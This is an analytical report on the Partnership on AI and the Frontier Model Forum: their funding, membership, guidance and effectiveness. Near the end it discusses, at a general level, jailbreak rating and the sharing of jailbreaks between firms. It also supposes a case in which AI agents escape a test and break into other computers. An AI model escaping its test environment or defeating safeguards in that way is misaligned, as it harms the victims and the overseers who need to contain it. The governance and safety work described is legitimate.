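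The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general operating support. Companies give the money as charitable contributions, cannot earmark it for particular projects, and receive no goods or services in exchange. For example, the *Funding Disclosure* attached to one of the Partnership's studies says that Apple contributes to the Partnership, but that the Partnership paid for the whole study itself, out of funds that Apple had not earmarked.

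Suppose a company gives $300,000 a year and learns that the Partnership is planning a study of how products like its own affect workers. The company cannot demand that its money go to something else, and it has no grant for that study to cancel, so it lacks the simplest way to buy a favourable result.

The company can still decline to pay next year. A loss of $300,000 would be a little under 4% of the Partnership's 2024 spending, perhaps two salaries, and the organisation could probably absorb it. It could not easily absorb the loss of all its corporate donors, who provide more than half of its revenue. The companies therefore have the most leverage when their interests coincide, because a recommendation that would be expensive for every AI developer could put most of the corporate money at risk. The staff know this, and rules about earmarking cannot stop them from considering it when they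 choose their wording.

There may also be exceptions to the policy, which covers "primary" corporate funding. In July 2026 the Partnership on AI announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record what they are doing to use AI responsibly. It said additional support from partners was helping to pay for the hub, but did not name those partners, which may not be companies. If some are, they are helping to fund a project that will assess companies' conduct.

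### Who belongs, and what they owe

An older Partnership on AI FAQ puts its membership at more than 50 organisations. That figure probably dates from before October 2018, when Dai reported more than 70 in *Baidu becomes first Chinese firm to join US-based group*. By the end of 2022 the Partnership had 104 partners in 16 countries, according to its *annual report 2022* (2023). It added 13 in 2025, and in April 2026 it admitted five more, including the law firm DLA Piper and the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. In July 2026 it had more than 150.

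These totals don't show that some partners have left. McKinsey, Samsung and the New York Times were on the Partnership on AI's partner list in about 2021 but were no longer on it by 2025. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020.

An organisation can apply at any time, and the board decides whether to admit it. Member companies make an annual contribution, but non-profit partners do not have to pay. The Partnership regards the contribution as a charitable gift, though in an older FAQ it used the term "membership dues", which is closer to how the payments work. When the Partnership announced a new member in 2018, it said that all members "endeavor to uphold" its tenets, general principles that include protecting people's privacy and being accountable to a broad range of those whom AI affects. Partners may also join working groups and steering committees. Membership does not commit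 them to adopting the Partnership's recommendations or to letting anyone check whether they have. By Askell and colleagues' five factors, membership can build some trust between rivals but does not penalise a company that cuts corners.

About 25 of the roughly 140 partners on the 2025 list are companies, but they provide more than half of the revenue and hold half of the board seats.

The frontier developers on that list are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developers are absent, though one of the Chinese developers used to be a member.

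### Baidu's entry and exit

Baidu joined the Partnership in October 2018 as its first Chinese member. It runs China's largest internet search service and had invested heavily in driverless cars and voice assistants. Its president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said that safety, fairness and transparency should not be an afterthought, and that Baidu wanted to share what it knew and learn from companies abroad. Lyons called any conversation about the future of AI that left out China "an incomplete conversation". The Partnership expected Baidu's researchers to join its working groups, and said that admitting Baidu was the start of the Partnership's entry into China, with more Chinese members to follow.

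None had followed by the time Baidu left in June 2020. Knight, in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, reported that the company had cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures. Slashdot's 2020 piece of the same title quoted a statement in which Baidu said it shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing a renewal. Lyons said that Baidu had a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021.

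Baidu could very likely have afforded the fee. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* cited an estimate from Wired, which published Knight's story, that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership. The same article put Baidu's 2019 revenue at $15.4 billion, so a $300,000 fee would have been about $2 of every $100,000 it took in. But a company cutting costs in a pandemic may cancel many small expenses it could afford, and a membership in a foreign non-profit is easy to cancel.

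Some experts thought politics was the more likely reason Baidu left. According to IndiaAI, an Indian technology site, the United States had put several Chinese AI companies on a list that restricted their dealings with American firms, and had tightened limits on the chips that Huawei could buy. In the same month that Baidu left, the American government joined the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 initiative unrelated to the Partnership on AI, partly to counter China. A Chinese company might well have found it awkward to keep paying for membership of an American-led organisation, and its American partners might have felt the same.

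The evidence for the political explanation is mostly timing. Nobody has produced a document or a named official to show that either government pushed Baidu out. Baidu's absence from the 2025 partner list fits the political explanation somewhat better than the financial one, since the money troubles of 2020 should have passed long before then. But both explanations could be true. If political tension had made the membership less useful, even a small fee might no longer have been worth paying. That would also suggest that Baidu had not been getting much from the Partnership to begin with.

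Baidu's departure reduced the Partnership's reach in China but did no visible damage to its finances. Contributions rose from $6.1 million in 2019 to $7.3 million in 2020. The 2025 partner list includes no Chinese companies, though it does include a few organisations with ties to China, such as Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety, and the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy. These partners may be able to bring the Partnership's ideas to Chinese researchers and officials, but they do not build frontier models. Even if every company in the Partnership fully followed its guidance, their Chinese competitors would have promised nothing, and any American executive who wanted to move faster could point that out.

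## What the Partnership on AI has produced and whether companies acted on it

The Partnership on AI has published guidance on subjects ranging from bail hearings to AI agents. A few companies have adopted particular recommendations, and others have described in writing how they applied them. Examples of a company giving up something profitable on the Partnership's advice are much harder to find.

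### How a question becomes guidance

The board approves the strategy, and the staff choose projects within it. The staff form a working group from partner organisations, draft a text with the group's help and ask other partners to comment.

The Partnership's first research report grew out of S.B. 10, a 2018 California law that was to replace cash bail with risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The law required the state's Judicial Council to deal with bias in the tools. That November the Partnership's staff asked academic partners to contribute to a statement to the council, and the project then expanded to cover the whole United States. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, said in an interview for VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI* that the staff had deliberately started with criminal justice because people's liberty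 was at stake.

Between 30 and 40 partners suggested changes to the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* or wrote parts of it, but none signed it. The Partnership warned readers not to take it as the view of any particular member, and Xiang would not name the contributors. Anonymity probably makes people speak more frankly, especially if their employer would dislike what they have to say. But it also lets a company help write a recommendation and then ignore it without outsiders noticing.

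The Partnership was more open about its guidance for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. According to the *PAI annual report 2023* (2024), work began with a workshop in April 2023. The draft came out that October, and the public had until mid-January to comment. In its press release, the Partnership on AI (2023) said it had consulted people from institutions including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which is not on the list of partners. Several board members and outside experts praised the draft, but again no company promised to follow it. The framework on synthetic media is the exception, because the organisations that joined it put their names to it and made a promise.

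Partners often disagree, sometimes about whether a technology should exist at all. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes a case from 2018, when Google released a set of images and a competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition. A working group briefly considered endorsing the project, but some members questioned whether anyone should make computers better at analysing pictures of people, and the Partnership did not endorse it. McGregor considered such arguments both a great weakness of the Partnership and its greatest asset, because people who have to listen to their opponents may slowly find common ground.

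The Partnership published what its experts agreed on about bail and noted where they disagreed. In 2020 it produced an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

### Risk assessment in criminal courts

The 2019 report set out ten requirements that courts and legislatures should meet before using risk assessment tools any further. They cover bias and accuracy, how judges and clerks understand the scores, and who may inspect the tools and their data.

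One of the main problems is validity, or whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the police arrest the residents of one neighbourhood twice as often as other people for the same conduct. A tool that learns from arrest records will rate those residents as more dangerous. It will even look accurate in tests, because the police will keep arresting them more often. Better software can't fix this if the records are misleading.

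Nearly all the experts agreed that courts should not detain anyone based on existing tools without an individual hearing, but they disagreed on whether a better tool could ever justify doing so. *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, a short note by Eckersley, who helped run the project, confirms that the group agreed on the requirements but not on whether such tools would ever be appropriate. Most of the people consulted also thought that legislators should compare the tools with other possible reforms, not only with the judges who decide now.

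Xiang said that no tool then available met the requirements. Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) accepted the report's principles, even though Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, had been a leader in putting such tools into use. Its support may mean that the report had persuaded a promoter of the tools, or that the requirements were mild enough for a promoter to accept. Californian voters rejected S.B. 10 in a referendum in November 2020, but nothing suggests that the Partnership's report was the reason. The Partnership was blunter that year about PATTERN, a tool that the federal Bureau of Prisons was using to help choose prisoners for early release during the pandemic, and said that the bureau should not use it.

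None of this required much of the Partnership's corporate members. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which belongs to the Partnership, pointed out in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) that none of the big companies in the Partnership sold risk assessment tools for bail hearings. The Partnership took no position on facial recognition, which several of those companies did sell.

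### Documentation, risky research and data workers

The Partnership aimed ABOUT ML, a project on documenting machine learning systems, more directly at developers. Users can learn from good documentation where a model's training data came from, what the model is for and where it tends to fail. The Partnership published a reference document in 2021 and tried out the approach in 2022 with the United Nations' humanitarian office, the financial software company Intuit, and Biologit, which makes software for monitoring drug safety.

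No frontier developer took part in the pilots. A data specialist at the United Nations office offered modest praise, saying that the work had helped his team set clearer goals, which made it easier to imagine improvements. Frontier developers now commonly publish a "model card" or "system card" with a new model, but Google researchers had proposed model cards in 2018, so ABOUT ML is at most partly responsible for the practice. The White House cited the project in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles.

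Also in 2021, the Partnership published recommendations on how researchers should handle work that others could misuse. Meta cited them the following year when it released OPT-175B, a large language model, but the citation does not show that they changed how Meta released the model.

There is better evidence that a company acted on a third publication of 2021, which covers data enrichment, the work of labelling training data and checking what models produce. Contractors often do this work for low pay. The Partnership recommends paying them more than the local living wage, testing instructions for clarity before issuing them, and giving workers a simple way to report problems. According to the Partnership, Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, adopted these recommendations in 2022. The Partnership does not say how many workers benefited or by how much. Following the recommendations costs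 money, though presumably little compared with training a model, and would not have delayed a release.

### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, who represented the non-profit XPRIZE Foundation in the Partnership, began work in late 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database. He took the idea from aviation, where investigators record accidents and near-misses so that airlines and manufacturers can learn from them. AI developers had no such record, and McGregor thought they kept repeating one another's mistakes.

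The database numbers each incident and groups news stories and other public reports about it. A social network about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate" and find the case of a man whom police arrested after software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The network's engineers couldn't rule out a similar mistake, but they could at least tell readers that a translation is automatic.

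The design also avoided some of the Partnership's usual arguments. McGregor left incidents untitled, partly because companies and campaigners would have struggled to agree on titles. Each partner could add its own classification, so a civil rights group might tag an incident as racial bias while a consultancy sorted it by industry.

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports, many of them about the same incidents, according to its *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022). In 2022, with five times its earlier funding, it moved to a new organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative. By November 2025 it covered more than 1,200 separate incidents, according to *The AI Incident Database* (2025), a guide from Virginia Commonwealth University.

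McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, based its framework for reporting AI incidents partly on this work. That framework led two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, to start work on their own incident standards. The database has therefore influenced how officials think about AI failures, and may be the most widely useful thing the Partnership has helped to create.

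The AI Incident Database has not led companies to share what they know about their own failures. McGregor had hoped that companies would become the main contributors, since their engineers can best explain why a system went wrong. He blames liability law. If a company writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone, a court can order it to hand that account over to lawyers suing the company. He points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for harm from social media addiction, with about two thousand similar cases pending. Reporting is also a collective action problem, because the company that reports a failure takes on the legal risk while its rivals get most of the benefit.

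McGregor now recommends a more limited approach, in which companies would collect incidents internally and their lawyers would turn the findings into engineering requirements without creating new liabilities. Governments would start with security incidents, which they already have some experience collecting. These may be sensible compromises, but competitors would not learn from incidents that a company keeps to itself.

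### Synthetic media

The Partnership spent four years and consulted more than 100 people and groups on its framework for synthetic media, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*. The framework, published in February 2023, has separate advice for companies that build the tools, people who make content with them and platforms that distribute the results. The advice covers consent, harmful uses such as fake intimate images, and ways of disclosing that AI has made or altered something. A company can put a label where viewers will see it, which the Partnership calls direct disclosure, or embed the information in the file.

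Ten organisations supported the framework at its launch, and the number later grew to 18. *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* says that supporters promise to take part in joint discussions and to write a case study every year on how they have used the framework. It also says that the Partnership on AI will not audit or certify them.

The Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* records that all 18 supporters wrote at least one case study. Many voluntary promises achieve less, although most supporters appear to have written only one rather than one a year. The Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) analyses the first 11 cases, including Adobe's account of how it built disclosure into its image generator, Firefly. TikTok described its new rules for labelling AI content. Meta and Microsoft contributed to a later group of cases, in which the Partnership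 on AI (2024) found that companies had trouble distinguishing AI-edited from AI-generated content and worried that audiences would tire of labels.

Google argues in its Partnership on AI case study, *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, that a plain label stating whether AI made or edited an image can make it harder for people to judge whether to trust it. For instance, a photograph with a harmless AI touch-up would carry the label, while a real photograph with a false caption would not. Google recommends prominent labels where deception could do serious harm. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits Google, which would have to label an enormous amount of material under a broader rule.

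The case studies are useful as accounts of practical problems but much weaker as evidence that the framework changed anything, because each organisation chose its own example and described its own conduct. Adobe and TikTok had other reasons to label AI content, including pressure from customers and governments, and might have done the same without the framework. The Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) describes the 18 cases as a limited sample in its closing recommendations.

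### Guidance for foundation models

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (October 2023) is the closest the Partnership has come to addressing how to release a dangerous model. Its central idea is that precautions should depend on what a model can do and how people will get access to it. It contains 22 guidelines, and developers choose a type of model and a type of release to see which ones apply.

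*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the website version of the Partnership on AI's guidance, describes three types of model. A specialised model does one fairly harmless job, such as generating music. The middle type covers chatbots, image generators and scientific models that somebody might misuse. A frontier model goes significantly beyond the current state of the art.

There are four types of release. In an open release, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. In a restricted release, customers use the model through the developer's servers or another controlled service, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off. A closed model stays inside the company except for limited testing. A research release shares a less finished model so other researchers can study or build on it.

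Most guidelines have baseline practices, the suggested minimum, and recommended practices that go further, but some have only one kind. The table compares the advice for a specialised model on open release and a frontier model on restricted release.

| | Specialised model, open release | Frontier model, restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| **Guidelines that apply** | 10 | 22 |
| **Before training** | No written plan | A written plan for data, tests and safety work |
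| **Security** | In line with the model's low risk | Comprehensive from the start of development |
| **Outside testing** | Advice from experts where appropriate (recommended only) | Access for outside evaluators, with enough time and computing power |
| **Limits on use** | Safety features that users cannot easily remove, if applicable | Identity checks, limits on the number of requests, content filters |
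| **After release** | Light monitoring of public feedback (recommended only) | Continuous monitoring, incident reporting and rules for withdrawing the model |

The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) gives an expanded checklist for a company planning a frontier model that customers will reach only through its servers. The checklist covers the whole life of the model. Before training, the company should forecast what the model will be able to do and write a "pre-systems card" that sets out its data, tests and safety plans. It should start with a small version and test for risks as it scales up. To go beyond the minimum, it can also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model is safe enough to develop.

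Once the model exists, the company should test it, let outsiders test it and hire independent experts to attack it. It should publish the results, along with basic facts about the model's size and training, unless publication would be dangerous. After release, it should watch for misuse and tell regulators about critical incidents. It should also decide in advance when it would restrict the model to fewer uses, suspend it or retire it for good. Other guidelines concern data workers' pay, energy use and any severe effects the company expects on jobs.

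The Partnership has no checklist for a company that wants to publish a frontier model's weights. This should be its longest checklist, because the Partnership says its advice becomes more extensive as models become more capable and more widely available. Instead, the website has a few sentences advising developers to begin with staged or restricted releases and to consider openness later, if safeguards prove adequate. The caution makes sense, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but a company that publishes them anyway gets no guidance on how to do it less dangerously. In November 2024 the Partnership added checklists for openly released general-purpose models and for frontier models that companies use only inside their own products, but it still had none for openly released frontier models.

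Much therefore depends on what counts as a frontier model. The website gives GPT-4, Claude and Llama as examples of the middle type, although GPT-4 was one of the strongest models when the guidance appeared and would probably have met the Frontier Model Forum's definition. The classification mattered to Meta, which was giving away Llama's weights, because it meant the advice to hold back frontier models did not apply to Llama. That made the guidance easier for Meta to support, and Joelle Pineau, then its vice-president for AI research and a vice-chair of the Partnership's board, praised it as one of the most comprehensive frameworks for an open approach.

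On the website, however, a model counts as a frontier model if it has any one of four features, one of which is that its provider lets it take actions in the real world. Most of today's AI agents would qualify by that test, including some fairly weak ones. A company with an ordinary agent could reasonably conclude either that all 22 guidelines applied to it or that only some did.

The guidance is also loosely worded. Outside evaluators should have "sufficient" access, and companies should address the risks they identify, but the guidance leaves each company to decide what level of danger should rule out releasing a model. The Partnership refers developers to the Frontier Model Forum for technical help with evaluations. It calls the guidance a framework and not a full set of instructions, which is fair, but an outsider would struggle to prove that a company had broken it.

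There is little evidence that companies adopted the Partnership's advice. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how developers and governments treat open models, found large differences in safety practice and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. The Partnership had published advice on that question more than two years earlier.

The Partnership has started to check some of this itself. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 developers for a report described in AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They examined whether the developers had improved at four practices, including reporting incidents and sharing information about how people use their models. This is stronger evidence than a case study because the developers do not choose what the researchers look at. It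 still depends on public documents, so it can show what a company discloses but not how carefully it works internally.

Regulation may be a more effective route. *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* offered the Partnership on AI's guidance as a model for the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI, and the Partnership later helped draft the EU's code of practice. Recommendations that enter such a code have a regulator's backing, which the Partnership cannot provide itself.

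In 2025 the Partnership turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and published three reports. One was on detecting failures in real time, which matters because an agent that misunderstands an instruction may delete files or send money before anybody reads its output. The other two were on governance. The Partnership is generous about recording uptake in its own timeline, but the timeline does not yet list a company that has acted on any of the three reports.

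### Access Now's resignation

The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year. It said in its resignation letter that it had learned from the discussions but had found a shrinking role for civil society. It had joined hoping to change how companies behaved, but had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.

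The letter also described a disagreement that better consultation would not have resolved. Access Now wanted governments to ban facial recognition and other biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance. More generally, it wanted some uses of AI prohibited outright ("red lines"), while other partners preferred to weigh risks case by case. Amazon and Microsoft, both partners, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, and a body that works by consensus was unlikely to call for a ban on its own members' products. Access Now concluded that it could not reconcile the Partnership's publications with its views.

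Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied in an interview with VentureBeat (2020). She said that changing industry practice takes time, that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years, and that companies had already made some incremental choices because of it. She gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a competition to detect deepfakes. She said work on fairness had also influenced companies, but would not say which had taken part. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions according to where it could have the most impact, and that it could still help others argue from better evidence.

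Access Now had the better case on the evidence of 2020. Joining a competition is a small change in conduct, and nobody can check a claim about unnamed companies. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to American police that June, but they did so during the largest protests in the country's history, and the Partnership had not asked them to. Lyons's request for patience proved partly justified, because DeepMind's adoption of the data-work recommendations and the synthetic media case studies came later, though these are still examples of companies improving how they do something they had already decided to do.

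Other campaign groups may also have lost interest, as Access Now did. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are not on the Partnership on AI's 2025 list, though they may have left for different reasons. The American Civil Liberties Union, which has also campaigned against facial recognition, is still a partner and has a seat on the board.

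### The charge of delaying regulation

Some critics think the Partnership and similar projects are worse than ineffective because they help companies avoid laws. Ochigame made this argument after 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame says a government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that don't hurt profits much, or restrict or ban it, and that technology companies can accept the first two. On this view, talk of "ethical AI" helps companies because it focuses attention on how to make a product fairer rather than on whether anyone should sell it.

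The main evidence about the Partnership concerns the statement on S.B. 10. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed risk assessment tools altogether and objected that the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. They urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to leave the Partnership. Ito stayed but complained privately that the Partnership would "water down" the lab's objections to such tools. According to Ochigame, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a founding co-chair of the Partnership, agreed at a meeting in January 2019 that promoting AI ethics had become a form of "whitewashing". Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

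Others made similar arguments that spring about company money in general. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused technology companies of "ethics washing", or paying for ethical debate to create an impression of action and so stall real regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). In an article excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler accepted that companies' input was essential but objected to their power to frame research on the effects of their own products. He wanted organisations that work on the fairness of AI to have public funding, peer review and openness to civil society. The Partnership would not meet his funding standard, since all the money it reports comes from companies and philanthropy. Benkler also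 called on governments to act as a counterweight to industry, in the Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Companies Are Shaping the Rules Governing AI* (2019).

The Partnership generally says that it does not lobby and that its work supports regulation. It told a congressional hearing in 2018 that it was a resource for policymakers. The Partnership on AI (2024) describes the synthetic media framework as a complement to regulation, not a substitute. In a 2023 statement, Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union took a similar position, praising the foundation model guidance and calling for urgent new regulation.

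Ochigame's account is valuable because Ochigame saw the drafts and the emails, but it gives only one side of the dispute. The final report on risk assessment was harsher than the draft Ochigame describes. It said the ten requirements were largely unfulfilled, and it asked legislators to consider whether other reforms would work better than any tool. Those are odd things to publish if the aim was to protect the technology. But the report still left open the possibility that better tools might one day be acceptable, which Ochigame's group most wanted to rule out.

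Nobody has shown that the Partnership delayed a particular law. That would require evidence that a bill was likely to pass but stalled because legislators decided to rely on voluntary guidance. The European Union regulated AI anyway, with the Partnership's help on the details. There is better support for a narrower criticism, that the Partnership's guidance almost always concerns how to build or release a system responsibly and rarely says that a company should not do so at all. This may not be deliberate, since consensus between companies and their critics would tend to produce the same result even if everyone involved were sincere. Still, a legislator who relied mainly on the Partnership's publications would find many suggestions for adjusting what companies do and few for banning it.

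### The Global AI Progress Hub

The Partnership now accepts that guidance alone is not enough. On 6 July 2026, during a United Nations meeting on AI governance, it announced the Global AI Progress Hub and an annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*. The Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the field had plenty of principles but lacked proof of what good practice looks like.

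The hub will cover organisations' actions, progress and results. It will start with the Partnership's own partners and later add other organisations, as well as promises that governments and companies make at international AI summits. The annual report is then meant to assess whether the recorded actions have had results outside the organisations that took them. A working group of partners and people from outside the Partnership will guide its methods. The Partnership on AI says the hub will open to the public in spring 2027.

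The early contributors include BBC StoryWorks, which makes films and other content for paying clients, and a series on AI from the think tank New America. Neither organization builds frontier models. Contributions are voluntary, so a developer with a poor or mixed record can leave the form blank or report only its better results. The synthetic media case studies had the same weakness.

The annual report could correct for this if its writers also assessed companies that submit nothing, as Pratt and Tanjaya did with their 13 developers. The report's writers would then have to name the companies that had not kept their promises, and some of those companies would probably be paying for part of the Partnership's work.

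## How the Frontier Model Forum shares warnings between rivals

The Frontier Model Forum tries to get companies to tell their closest competitors about dangers, sometimes including those in their own products, even though the companies find this uncomfortable. In June 2026 its six members were still Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers do not belong, so a warning sent to every member still doesn't reach several companies that build very capable models.

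### Governance and money

The member firms control the Forum. Each has one representative on the operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The board has no outside directors, whereas half of the Partnership on AI's directors come from non-profit and public bodies. In 2023 the founders planned to set up an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds within months, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. Neither the Forum's governance page nor its latest annual report names one.

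Four of the six Frontier Model Forum directors listed in that report work on policy or external affairs for their companies. They are unlikely to discover a jailbreak themselves, but they may be well placed to persuade a company's lawyers to let someone share it.

The Forum has the same tax status as trade associations and chambers of commerce, while the Partnership is a charity. The Forum's six members fund it through fees. It received $3 million in the 2025 financial year, 50% more than the year before, which would be about $500,000 from each member if they paid equally.

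The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, originally ran the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which put some distance between the companies and the researchers they funded. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work such as biosafety tests and ways to spot deceptive behaviour in AI. In November 2025 the Forum awarded another $5.2 million to 11 recipients, and it plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent gaps.

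One grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model would help someone make a bacterial weapon. It had not released them by the end of 2025, because it first wanted to check whether the prompts themselves were dangerous. All the member firms probably want a good test of this kind. How the fund handled a proposal to study something embarrassing to one of them would be better evidence of its independence, now that the companies control the body that chooses the recipients.

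### Guidance on testing

A warning is more useful if the sender and the recipient measure danger the same way. Most frontier developers have a frontier AI framework, a written policy covering which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what results would worry it and how it would respond. If one company sets a much lower threshold for biological risk than another, its warning that a model has crossed that threshold may mean little to the other company.

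The Forum has tried to make these frameworks more alike through a series of technical reports, which it began publishing in April 2025. The first is about frontier capability assessments, which companies use to test whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a weapon. Others cover how to classify risks, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The Forum added a report on advanced cyberattacks in February 2026.

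The Frontier Model Forum describes its report on capability assessments as a snapshot of current practice. A company with weak tests can use the report to learn what its rivals do, but does not have to match them. The Forum's reports may have more influence later, because it also contributes to formal standards. In June, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee about continuing efforts to standardise frontier AI frameworks (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

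In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a method for comparing jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A short phrase that anyone could copy to get working attack code should therefore rank well above a technique that takes an expert days and produces only general advice. Without a common scale, a company might waste time on the second kind and leave the first unfixed.

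The Forum has not yet shown that different assessors will give the same jailbreak similar scores, and says it will test this. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Executives from five member firms praised the framework in the announcement. No Meta executive did, though that alone does not show that Meta objected.

### How the agreement works

The members took about a year to agree on how to share information they would not publish. Their technical experts and lawyers had to define what they could exchange and arrange legal protections. In the meantime, the Forum practised on public material. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum alerted researchers at the other firms, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the member firms had signed the agreement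 by the time the Forum announced it on 28 March 2025.

The agreement covers three categories of information. The examples below are illustrations based on the Forum's own, which are shorter.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its behaviour | A jailbreak that gets several companies' models to answer requests they should refuse |
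| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | The internet addresses a hacking group uses when it tries to steal a model's weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | A test result showing that a new model can carry out a cyberattack by itself |

Suppose a company's security team finds a jailbreak that unlocks advice on making a pathogen. The team has to decide whether the finding belongs in one of the categories and whether to share it. The agreement allows members to share but, as far as the Forum has described it, does not require them to. If the company shares the finding, it sends the details through the Forum's private channel, perhaps with the prompts so that other firms can try them. The Forum has not said whether every warning goes to all the other members or whether the sender can choose the recipients.

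The recipients may then use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. A recipient could add the jailbreak to its own tests, strengthen its filters, or generate training examples that teach its model to refuse such requests. It could also use the information to plan for incidents or write internal policy, but not to improve a product in ways unrelated to safety.

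That restriction is probably easiest to respect for jailbreaks. A warning about a capability is more sensitive, because competitors also learn from it how far the sender has got. An executive who learns that a rival's unreleased model can run a cyberattack by itself cannot forget it when the company next discusses how fast to move. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, disaster was more likely when teams knew one another's capabilities. A company might therefore have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to hesitate before sending such a warning.

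The members have published neither the text of the agreement nor anything they have sent under it. Some of this secrecy is necessary, since publishing a working jailbreak would help the people the warning was meant to stop. It is harder to see why the rules have to be secret.

### What members have shared

The Forum reported on the agreement's first year in February 2026. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had exchanged information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare material on "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that might come from either a researcher or an attacker. This material includes sets of test questions and advice on how a model should respond.

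In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum added that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It did not identify the improvements or the firms, or say how many warnings were shared. In *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Future of Life Institute had judged the details of how members implemented and used the agreement to be unclear, and later updates have done little to clarify them.

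Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the six companies send a warning every day or only a few each year, whether one member supplies most of the information while another only receives it, or how quickly anyone acts on a warning. The claim of concrete improvements may well be true, since engineers who receive a jailbreak that works on their own model would have an obvious reason to fix it. But only the Forum has vouched for the arrangement, which it runs on behalf of the companies that use it. The Forum could answer some of these questions without revealing anything dangerous, for example by publishing the yearly number of warnings in each category.

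The Forum plans to try sharing warnings with frontier developers outside its membership, and later perhaps with governments. That would help fill the gap left by non-members such as xAI, but each new recipient could leak or misuse the warnings.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In the May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of knowledge, generally before anything has gone badly wrong. Incident reporting is formally notifying a public authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is stopping the damage and repairing it.

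If a company discovers that its AI agents have escaped from a test and entered somebody else's computers, for example, it has to shut down the agents and help the victim change its passwords, which is incident response. Depending on the law, it may also have to notify a government agency, which is incident reporting. Telling other developers how the agents got out, so they can check their own test systems, would be information sharing. A company could do any one of these well and neglect the others.

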